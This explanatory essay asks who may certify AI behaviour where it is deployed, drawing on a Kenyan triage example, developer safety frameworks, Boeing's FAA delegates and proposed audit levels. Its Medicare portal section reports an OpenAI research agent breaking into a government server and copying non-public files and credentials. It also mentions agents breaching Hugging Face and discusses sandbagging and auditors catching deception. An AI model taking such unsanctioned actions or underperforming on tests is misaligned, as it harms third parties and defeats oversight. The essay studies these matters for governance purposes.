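# Who may certify how AI systems behave where they are used

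## What it means to certify an AI system

In certification, an independent body examines a product, process or organisation and formally states that it meets a set of requirements. People rely on it for food handling, information security and the software that controls dangerous machinery. Certification of AI systems is still new. Developers do most of the testing themselves, in a few laboratories and largely in English, but hospitals, offices and public services then use the systems in other countries and languages. It is not yet settled who may certify how the systems behave there.

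In an invented example, a company in California trains a general-purpose language model, and a European firm uses the model to build a triage assistant, which it sells to a clinic in Kenya. When a patient arrives, a nurse types the complaint in Kiswahili, and the assistant proposes one of three queues: see now, see today, or can wait. The nurse then decides which queue the patient joins. Before the clinic's director switches the assistant on, she wants a statement that it behaves acceptably in her clinic, signed by someone with a good claim to do so.

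Several parties could certify the assistant. The Californian developer could do it because it knows the model best, or the European firm could because it knows the product. A private assessor with no stake in the sale could examine the assistant for a fee. A public authority could approve it, though it is unclear which one, since Kenyan regulators have power over the clinic and European regulators have power over the seller. The clinic could also run its own trial or ask a Kenyan teaching hospital to run one. None of these options would be absurd, but the certificates would cover rather different things.

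### Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation

Most of the vocabulary comes from the international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), whose terms are common to every trade that checks things against rules. The broadest term, conformity assessment, means any demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements, whether the maker or someone else does the work.

An evaluation measures what an AI system does under stated conditions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define the word similarly, as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses AI systems or the organisations that run them. The nearest term in the ISO/IEC vocabulary is "testing". A researcher who gives the Californian model a set of written case histories and reports how often it picks the right urgency is carrying out an evaluation. The researcher promises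 nothing and need not set a pass mark.

An auditor gathers information and judges how far it meets requirements set beforehand. An audit can examine an organisation's practices as well as its software. For example, an auditor might check whether the European firm logs complaints and retests the assistant after each change of model, as its own policy requires.

ISO/IEC calls a formal statement that something meets its requirements an "attestation". An attestation is a declaration if the maker issues it and a certification if an independent third party does. Accreditation is a third party's attestation that an assessor, such as a laboratory or a certifier, is competent, impartial and consistent at a specific kind of work. Every attestation has a scope, the range of things and characteristics it covers, and carries no legal guarantee by itself.

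The first party is whoever provides the object under assessment, including any outside consultant the provider controls. The second party has an interest in the object as a user, like a buyer or a consumer group. The third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. An organization's role depends on which object is being assessed. The European firm buys the model and makes the triage assistant, so it is a second party for the model and the first party for the assistant. The clinic buys the assistant, but if the assessment covers how the assistant works among the clinic's own nurses, the clinic is arguably part of the object under assessment, and its verdict starts to look like a first-party declaration.

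ISO/IEC's terms fit regulators awkwardly. Its examples of second parties include those who protect consumers, because they represent users, and it has no name for attestation by a second party. On a strict reading, then, a Kenyan regulator who approved the assistant would not be certifying it. Ordinary usage is looser, and the US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, speaks of certifying aircraft. Whatever it is called, a public approval may well carry more weight than a private certificate.

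By these definitions, most AI test results that companies and researchers publish are evaluations, not certificates, even when they come from credible outsiders. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) mentions a July 2026 result in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, recorded nineteen cases across ten evaluation runs of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. To turn this useful result into a certificate, someone would have to decide how many such cases are too many for a specific version and use, then sign the certificate.

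When a developer states that its model meets the developer's own safety thresholds, it is issuing a declaration. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, complained at a workshop in October 2024 that companies write their own tests and grade themselves, according to the blog Freedom to Tinker. *The Missing Layer*, by fathomai, argues that most of what the industry calls evaluation is basic benchmarking and testing. It adds that some practitioners do more serious assurance work, but that the organisations and overseers who would have to rely on this work do not yet generally recognise it. The group campaigns for licensed assessors, so it has a reason to find current practice wanting. But however good the test, a benchmark score does not give its reader a statement of conformity to rely on.

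### The chain behind a certificate

Suppose a testing firm in Nairobi offers to sign a certificate for a clinic's AI assistant, and the clinic's director has never heard of the firm. She may reasonably ask what the firm checked the assistant against, how it tested the assistant, and who vouches for the firm.

Older trades divide certification among several parties. Someone writes down a requirement, such as that the assistant must never put a patient with certain danger signs in the slowest queue. A laboratory tests the assistant by a fixed procedure. A certifier reviews the results and issues the certificate if it decides they show that the assistant meets the requirement. An accreditor has checked beforehand that the laboratory and the certifier can do this kind of work, and a public body recognises the accreditor. After the certificate is issued, the checks are repeated so that it stays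 valid, which ISO/IEC calls surveillance. The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

Accreditors are mostly obscure institutions. In the United States, ANAB accredits laboratories under one international standard and product certifiers under others, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity Assessment Vocabulary Released*. The Standards Council of Canada and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service do similar work. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report by academics, auditors and technology companies, cites them as examples and adds that most certification systems rely on some degree of government oversight. According to ISO/IEC, an accreditor's authority can come from government, but also from contracts, the owner of a certification scheme or acceptance in the market.

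Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit or certify AI evaluators exist yet. Their paper is about private assessors that a government would license to check AI systems. A standard does exist for bodies that certify AI management systems, but that certification covers how a company manages its AI, not how its product behaves. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors of the leading AI companies and, above it, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" whose standards a government would approve, but both are still proposals.

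The first link is also weak. The Certification Working Group found that early AI standards centred on how companies make and carry out decisions and gave little direction on what those decisions should aim at. Its members did not think standards committees should supply that direction, because they see acceptable behaviour as a matter for legitimate government. In the clinic's case, laboratory testing cannot settle how many patients it is acceptable for the assistant to wrongly tell to wait in exchange for a shorter queue for the rest.

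Accreditation also has to specify what an assessor is qualified to evaluate. At the 2024 workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI noted that there was no clear framework for deciding which outside evaluators are trustworthy, and in what areas. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the overseeing body designate assessors for defined categories of work, so that an organisation fit to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms could not assess cyber capabilities on the same credential. A laboratory with an excellent record in English-language software security would have no special standing to assess triage in Kiswahili.

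Even with every link in place, a regulator, court, insurer or buyer still decides what to do with an assessor's findings, which Kalkar and colleagues describe as "evidence, not verdicts". A certificate does not itself grant permission to use a system, and the director could read a favourable one and still leave the assistant switched off.

### Model, product and place of use

A certificate can be about three quite different things here, and the candidates' statements might run as follows.

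- About the model: this version assigns the correct urgency to written English case histories as often as experienced doctors do.
- About the product: this release of the triage assistant, running on that version of the model, asks about danger signs before it proposes a queue.
- About the product in one place of use: nurses who work with the assistant in Kiswahili at this clinic send patients to the right queue.

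Suppose the statement about the model is true and the testing behind it was flawless. The European firm has since added its own instructions. Its software also translates the nurse's Kiswahili into English and shortens long entries to save money. Each step changes what the model receives. At the clinic, nurses abbreviate, mix in English drug names and leave out what they can see for themselves. The illnesses differ too, so a fever that would suggest influenza in a Californian case history may well be malaria. Nurses must then decide what to do with the model's proposals, and a tired nurse may accept all of them or stop reading them. Any of this can put a patient in the wrong queue, even though the model would still get the score its developer reported.

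The assistant may work well in Kiswahili, but someone has to check, because the true statement about the model doesn't settle the question. In ISO/IEC terms, verification confirms that a claim about what has already happened, such as a score, is true, while validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. The director is asking for validation, which requires less than showing that the claim is true.

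Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of treating a part as if it were enough to judge the whole. They use it mainly to argue that auditors should examine a whole AI company and not just its models, and they leave out companies that only deploy what others have built. But the same reasoning applies to deployment, and they agree that high-risk settings will probably need their own assessments. *The Open Box Fallacy* (2026), a position paper, goes further and argues that authorisation should cover a deployment in a specific domain, never a model in general, because a model's ability is uneven even across neighbouring tasks. Kalkar and colleagues hold much the same view, and would not let a finding carry over automatically to another workflow, jurisdiction or group of users.

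A certificate for the clinic needs evidence about the model as well as about the clinic. A trial there could go well for months without showing how the model handles an unusual request that no nurse happens to type. Schwab and colleagues point out that every system built on a model inherits the capabilities the model gained in training, and that no single application reveals them. Brundage and colleagues think an audit of a downstream company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model.

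A certificate also needs to identify what it covers, and "the Californian model" would be too vague. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed twelve systems for reporting flaws in AI products. Developers told them that a single name such as Claude spans several model families, versions and modes, and reaches users through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. To fix a flaw, developers need to know the version, the channel and the location, but most of the reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

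Kalkar and colleagues would attach a far more exact record to each finding. For the clinic, it would list the release and its components, the connected patient-record system, permitted and excluded uses (adults only, perhaps), the nurses and patients concerned, who makes the final decision, what safeguards the finding assumes, and whatever the assessor left out. Someone must then supply evidence on each item. The Certification Working Group found in 2024 that the field had no well-developed scheme for deciding who is responsible for what, or whom a certifier should ask to verify a particular claim about a particular implementation. If the assistant mishandles a Kiswahili phrase, the cause could be the developer's training data, the European firm's translation step or the clinic's forms, and each party can blame the others.

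### Four grounds for signing

Saying that someone "may" certify an AI system can mean that they have legal authority (the law gives their statement some effect), competence (they know enough to make it), independence (they are free enough of the seller to be believed), or access (they have seen the evidence). A candidate can have one of these without the others.

Legal authority over AI is limited. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no developer of the most advanced models. They found that, as of July 2026, almost every body tasked with evaluating AI lacked the power to act on its findings, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU imposed a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Kenya, one of the twenty, is drafting some of the group's more demanding obligations for providers. For now, a Kenyan authority can direct the clinic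 much more easily than the company in California.

Competence includes at least two different skills. One is knowing how to probe a language model, and another is knowing how a Kenyan nurse describes a sick child. Kalkar and colleagues would include both skills on one team.

ISO/IEC uses "independence" to mean freedom from another's control and "impartiality" to mean objectivity about the outcome. An organization can be independent without being impartial. For example, a Kenyan hospital that has already paid for the assistant is free of the developer's control but may still badly want the trial to succeed. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* names impartiality, competence and professionalism as the qualities that assessors themselves must show.

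The candidates differ most in their access to information. The developer holds the upstream information about how it built, trained and tested the model. The downstream information, such as logs, complaints and how staff work with the assistant, comes from the clinic, and Kalkar and colleagues note that often nobody collects it. Brundage and colleagues describe a related problem in which a company's own staff lack credibility despite having access, while credible outsiders often lack access.

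| Candidate | Legal authority | Competence | Independence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can declare, but binds nobody else | Deep on the model, slight on the clinic | None | Full upstream, little downstream |
| Private assessor | Whatever a law, a contract or the market grants | Strong on test methods, may need local partners | Depends on who chooses and pays | Whatever the developer and the clinic agree to show |
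| Public authority | Strong at home, weak abroad | Short of AI specialists | Usually free of the seller, open to political pressure | Can compel it where a statute allows |
| Assessor in the place of use | Often only the choice to use or refuse | Knows the language, patients and workflow | Free of the developer, perhaps not of the clinic | Good downstream, very little upstream |

Every row in the table has a weakness, so the disagreement over who should sign is largely about which weaknesses could be fixed and what fixing them would take. If laboratory results reliably held in clinics, it would matter much less that the developer doesn't know this particular clinic. A private assessor is a better choice if developers can be made to open their files and someone else can pay for the assessment. An authority needs requirements good enough to enforce. A local assessor's finding is more useful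 if it also applies to the next clinic and still holds after the developer's next update.

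## The case for the developer's own evaluators

The Californian company that trained the model behind the clinic's triage assistant has much more knowledge of the model, and access to it, than anyone else who might assess it. Its engineers have the weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model. They know what text the model learned from, which behaviour they later rewarded and how earlier versions went wrong. They can run it thousands of times overnight with the safeguards switched off, while an outside tester often gets a few weeks with a nearly finished version.

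The developer can better judge what a test result means because it can search the model's training data. Suppose the model sorts 95 out of 100 written case histories correctly. If those histories were in its training data, the score may reflect memory more than skill. An outsider usually has to guess whether they were.

The developer can also fix the problems it finds. A laboratory in Nairobi that found the model underrating fevers in infants could report it, but the developer could retrain the model and delay its release in the meantime. An unreleased OpenAI model reached outside systems during internal cyber tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, a step no outside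 assessor had the power to order.

Liability also gives developers a reason to look for faults in their own systems. A revised EU directive on product liability, which covers products sold from December 2026, treats software as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. The incentive is weaker where suing is hard, as it would be for a Kenyan family with a claim against a Californian company, and compensation comes only after the harm.

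Lawmakers have accepted this kind of reasoning before. EU rules let the makers of many high-risk AI systems assess their own systems, and US law lets carmakers certify their own cars.

### From test results to a release decision

Most leading developers now follow their own written safety policies. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve companies had such a policy when it compiled *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These companies typically test their models during training, before release and afterwards.

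The procedure starts from a harm, such as a model helping someone break into a power network. The developer then describes how capable a model would have to be for that harm to become realistic, and makes that level a threshold. OpenAI set two such thresholds in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which it has since decided to rewrite. A model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the "Critical" level could open new ones.

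Testers next try to get the best possible performance out of the model. They may remove its tendency to refuse, give it tools and allow it many attempts, because a weaker test would make it look safer than it is. If the model reaches the threshold, or the testers cannot rule out that it does, engineers add safeguards, which might include training it to refuse certain requests, filters that block them, or limits on who gets access. Other staff test the safeguards by attacking them. At OpenAI, under the 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads the evidence on capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The company then publishes a system card, a document that reports the tests and the reasoning behind the release.

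A model that crosses a threshold can still be released. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later it began rolling the model out. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers has full access. In the developers' view, this is how the procedure should work, because the people who understood the danger best also built the restrictions.

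A test score also does not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers, but still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Someone at Anthropic had to decide how much help was too much. The people who ran the tests may well be the best judges of that, but their employer earns money if the answer is favourable. A reader of the card cannot repeat the judgement without the underlying evidence.

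A safety case at least shows the developer's reasoning. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace their use to safety-critical industries. The developer states one overall claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, categorize the arguments an AI developer can make. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the model would behave well even though it could do harm.

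Suppose a developer claims that its agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, cannot tamper with other people's computers during training. The developer might support this by claiming that the agent reads only stored copies of web pages and never connects to the live internet. The evidence would be the network settings and a record of engineers trying and failing to reach the internet from the agent's environment. A critic can then challenge a specific step. If the agent does have a live connection, the supporting claim is false and the developer needs another argument.

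A safety case for releasing the Californian model would need further claims to cover its use in the clinic, and the developer would have to get the evidence for those claims from someone else.

### Watching the model in use

Some of that evidence may reach the developer automatically. When the European firm's software sends a nurse's entry to the model over the internet, the request passes through the developer's computers, and the developer can keep a log. Automatic filters can scan the log for signs of trouble. Staff can examine what the filters flag, look for the same pattern among other customers and trace it to a particular version of the model. If a new version starts telling patients with chest pain to wait, the developer could notice the pattern across a thousand clinics, even though each clinic would take its own case for an isolated mistake.

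Developers can study some of how their systems are used without reading individual conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Anthropic in which a model summarises each conversation, leaves out private details and groups similar summaries together. Analysts see only the groups, but can still discover uses that nobody thought to test for, including use in languages that the developer's own tests neglect.

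But a log records the exchange and seldom shows what happened afterward. The developer might see an English translation of the nurse's entry and the queue the model proposed, but not whether the nurse agreed, what she had noticed and left out, or whether the child recovered. A polite exchange would be little evidence that the patient was in the right queue.

What the developer can see also depends on how the customer runs the model. If the European firm downloads the weights and runs the model on its own servers, the developer receives no logs and cannot withdraw a faulty version. Even when the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer has agreed with some business customers to keep no records. If the firm rewrites its instructions, the developer may have the new text in its logs but won't know why the firm changed it or what the nurses now see on their screens. If the assistant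 can book appointments in the clinic's records, the developer can see the command the model sent, but not whether the records were correct or whether the appointment existed the next morning.

The argument from knowledge and access is strongest for the model itself and for products that the developer runs under its own name. The Medicare portal case tests the argument where the developer's knowledge and access should be greatest, because OpenAI built the model, ran it and kept the logs.

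### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its products. OpenAI gave the model research questions of the sort users might ask, including one about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces the company's explanation that its models should answer such questions from published statistics.

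The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password, and copied non-public files and aggregate statistics. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent opened anyone's medical records.

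Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the sequence of events from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. Some accounts differ by a day because of the time difference with California. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), for instance, dates the breach to 18 June.

| Date in eastern Australia | OpenAI | Australian government |
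|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Holds records of the agent's activity, which nobody reviews | Runs the server that the agent enters, and notices nothing |
| 12 August | Has documented the breach internally by this date | Still unaware |
| 10 September | Emails an inbox for public security tips | Nobody notices the email that day |
| 11 to 15 September | Has offered a briefing and supporting evidence | Staff find the email, confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
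| 19 September | Holds several discussions with Services Australia | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health portal gives the developers' case some support, because only people with the agent's logs found it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" if his company had not written. Services Australia ran the server and could in principle have spotted the intruder. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why government systems had not.

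Even with the logs, they took eight weeks to find it, and they were looking only because of a different incident. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then began reviewing its earlier training and testing.

OpenAI then waited four more weeks to tell Australia. It attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon gave much the same reason at the hearing and conceded that the company should have shared partial information sooner. Australia's own delay was shorter and resulted partly from where OpenAI had sent its message.

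Even after those four weeks, the first account was incomplete. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. On 18 September the government repeated that reassurance in a briefing for the responsible minister and described the incident as "low impact". Ten days later OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved, as IT-Online reported. Further review may have turned them up, but by then the government had briefed its own minister in terms close to those of the company whose model had caused the breach.

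Nobody had certified anything, so this was not strictly a failure of certification. The model was not on sale and Services Australia was not a customer, so a certificate for any product that OpenAI sold would not have helped the agency. The usual release decision also comes too late for such a case. OpenAI applies the procedures in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to certain powerful models that it has released, and only sometimes to models in internal use. A developer that wants others to trust its judgement therefore needs a safety case for training too. In June, that safety case would have relied on a false claim about stored web pages.

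OpenAI's research agents now read cached web content instead of the live internet, and alarms alert staff when a model connects in an unexpected way. Kwon said the alarms let the company notify the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). Information Age reported that OpenAI's retrospective search covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses some 7,000 dedicated processors and costs more than US$500,000 a day. By the time of that report, OpenAI had informed over 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of its conversation records and reported no similar cases on Australian government sites. An outside assessor seems unlikely to pay for searches like these, but would also find it hard to confirm Anthropic's negative result.

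Australian politicians concluded that companies should not be the only ones to see such records. In October a parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review. Infobae described mandatory reporting as decided, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports more cautiously that the review asks officials to consider reporting deadlines and creates no new duty yet.

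### Boeing's delegates

American aviation has a much longer record of letting a manufacturer's staff assess its products. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it delegates much of the work to manufacturers' employees. The company pays these delegates, but they act for the FAA when they find that a design meets the rules. Under an arrangement that began in 2009, Boeing chose its own delegates and the FAA supervised the unit they worked in.

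Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers told the inspector general that they did not.

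*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (majority staff of the House transportation committee, 2020) reports that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. At least four delegates knew of the session, but the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the delegates who answered reported possible undue pressure.

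An international panel of aviation regulators placed much of the blame on the FAA (*Joint Authorities Technical Review*, 2019). It found that the agency knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. The panel also found signs that delegates faced undue pressure.

Boeing had the access that AI developers stress, and the delegates also had legal authority. The right people knew about the slow reaction in the simulator, but the information didn't reach anyone who could refuse approval without worrying about Boeing's delivery schedule.

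Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The Act requires the FAA to approve delegates individually and manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, such as changes to systems like MCAS. It also penalises supervisors who interfere with a delegate's work. Before delegating findings on a critical design feature, the FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind it. An expert panel reported to the FAA in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against delegates, but that some remained, for example through decisions on pay.

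### What the developers can answer

Developers can reply that an outsider would have done no better in either case. An independent assessor who visited OpenAI in July would have had to ask OpenAI for the agent's logs and know which of billions of runs to ask about. The FAA was an outsider with legal powers, and its engineers still worked from Boeing's documents. On this view, the remedy is to require developers to disclose, with real penalties if they don't, and to let them keep certifying their own systems because they know them best.

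The reply is right that independence alone would not have uncovered the simulator session. But an independent assessor with a right to search the records would not have had to wait for a delegate to volunteer it, and would have had no stake in the delivery date. A duty to disclose does little unless someone outside the company can find out when the company has broken it.

The aviation record as a whole gives developers a better argument. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary to review the FAA's procedures judged the certification system effective and favoured keeping delegation. Commercial flying in the United States had become very safe under that system. Even after the accidents, the FAA returned to delegation in steps. It took over the final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, then in September 2025 let Boeing's delegates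 issue some of them again, in alternate weeks with its own inspectors. The FAA could compare the two sets of results and take the work back.

No public body in the United States holds that position over OpenAI or Anthropic. Each company's evaluators work only for that company, under thresholds it wrote and can rewrite. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the option to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI does not defend this arrangement as permanent. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national safety rules tied to what models can do (Lehane, 2026). He published the piece on 9 September, the same day, California time, that his colleagues emailed Services Australia.

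The arrangement for the American companies is lighter so far. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the terms reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026), each company is to maintain internal controls, engage an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for the matter. These provisions would let someone other than the evaluators' own managers ask about a test result, and that could have helped Boeing's delegates. But the Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company could ignore its auditor without breaking the law.

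## The case for independent private assessors

Under the White House Accord, each company is to engage an external auditor, but nobody has settled who would pay the auditors, how much they could see or whom they would report to (CNBC, October 2026). Brundage and colleagues go further by describing what a serious private audit of an AI company would involve. So does Fathom, an American policy non-profit, which wants governments to license private assessors and let developers choose among them.

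Private assessors could examine evidence about a model that developers have good reasons to keep secret, since it may contain trade secrets or show attackers how to get around the safeguards. The clinic's director could not interpret most of this evidence anyway. Companies in other trades show confidential records to financial auditors, possible buyers and hackers hired to look for weaknesses, and outsiders then rely on what these people conclude. An assessor who did the same for the Californian model would spare thousands of clinics from each trying to repeat the work. The assessor would also see how several developers work internally, and could notice that one had already solved a problem that another had missed.

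Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors to public ones because governments struggle to hire and keep specialists and to adapt as fast as the technology changes. They also don't want the institutions that regulate AI and use it for national security to do all the auditing. Governments would still set minimum standards, supervise the auditors and punish negligent ones. But some of their best evidence that outsiders find real problems comes from governments. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested models before release and found safety issues that the developers then fixed. That supports outside testing in general more than private testing in particular.

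### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" to mean a third party rigorously verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The auditors would examine deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

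An audit can be shallow or deep, and someone who reads that a company passed needs to know which. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes the company's word for.

An AAL-1 audit ("limited assurance") covers one system and typically takes a few weeks. The auditors query several versions of the model through the developer's programming interface, with the safety filters on and off. They run their own private tests for dangerous abilities, such as writing working attack code, interview a few key staff and read the documents that the company provides. They mostly rely on the company's word about how it trained the model and whether staff do what the documents describe. They might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks,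 but they could not rule out an ability that takes more skill to draw out, or the existence of another system that nobody mentioned.

At AAL-2 ("moderate assurance") the auditors stay for months and rely mainly on what they have checked themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests, read samples of its training logs and ask staff in several departments how decisions really get made. They look for sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could, and check that customers get the same model the auditors examined. They could then report that the company's test results are reliable and that it followed its own release procedure. They still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

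For AAL-3 ("high assurance"), the lead auditor works with the company for several years and may investigate any system or decision. Automatic monitoring tracks the models and the company's use of computing power, so the auditors can compare the computing time used with the training runs the company declared. They could conclude that the company had done no secret training run above an agreed size. That conclusion depends on the monitoring equipment working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent.

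AAL-4 ("very high assurance") is for a company that may be trying hard to cheat. Several separately chosen teams inspect the premises at short notice, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as checking compliance with an AI safety agreement between the United States and China, and think governments would probably have to take part. A completely new method of evasion could still get past the auditors.

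OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal roughly illustrates what auditors could detect at each level. The agent's model was never meant for release, so an AAL-1 audit of one of OpenAI's products would probably not have covered it. AAL-2 auditors might have discovered that the agent had a live internet connection if their sample of training logs included the right run. AAL-3 auditors would have had access to every log and automatic tools to search them, so they would have been much more likely to discover the connection.

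Deeper audits cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they described only AAL-1 as achievable immediately, and counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become workable by mid-2026 if the field invested in common methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, and guessed that AAL-3 might become so in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. On these estimates, nobody could yet carry out an audit that could expose deliberate deception, which is the kind a distrustful outsider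 would most want.

### A market of licensed assessors

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2023. Governments would require AI companies to buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators, which would compete for the companies' business. Brundage and colleagues concentrate on what auditors should do, while this proposal is more about why developers would submit to assessment and how a government could oversee it without running the tests itself.

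For the triage assistant, a government might set a target outcome, say that no more than one in a thousand patients with danger signs may end up in the slowest queue. It would then license several assessors and let them choose their own tests. One assessor might hire actors to play patients, and another might compare the assistant's past proposals with doctors' notes. The European firm would choose an assessor, which would either certify the assistant or refuse. If the certified assistant later missed the target by a wide margin, the government could withdraw the assessor's licence. Officials would have to know what result they want and measure whether they got it, but they wouldn't have to be experts in testing language models. Competition should also give the assessors a reason to develop better tests.

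Fathom introduced its version in June 2025 and calls the assessors independent verification organisations (IVOs). Scholl, who objects to the whole approach in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, explains that developers opt in and in return get partial protection from certain kinds of liability. Scholl also notes that Fathom's assessors, unlike Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, could not impose meaningful penalties on a developer and still keep it as a client.

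California's SB 813 shows what the liability protection might look like. Fathom was the bill's source, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators. In an early version, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person overcame that presumption with evidence. A developer that expected lawsuits could have found this protection well worth the price of an assessment.

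Brundage and colleagues warn that granting a broad liability shield in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a system in a way that even best practice could not plausibly have prevented. California's legislators dropped the presumption from the bill before passing it. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

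Scholl worries most that competition would favour assessors that are fast, cheap and no stricter than their licence demands, as happened with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Customers might not correct this. People who buy a building want a strict fire code, but some buyers of AI may be happy with a lenient assessor, because much of the potential harm would fall on others. A government could assign assessors at random so that developers can't shop for an easy one, but Scholl replies that this would also remove the competition that was supposed to improve the tests.

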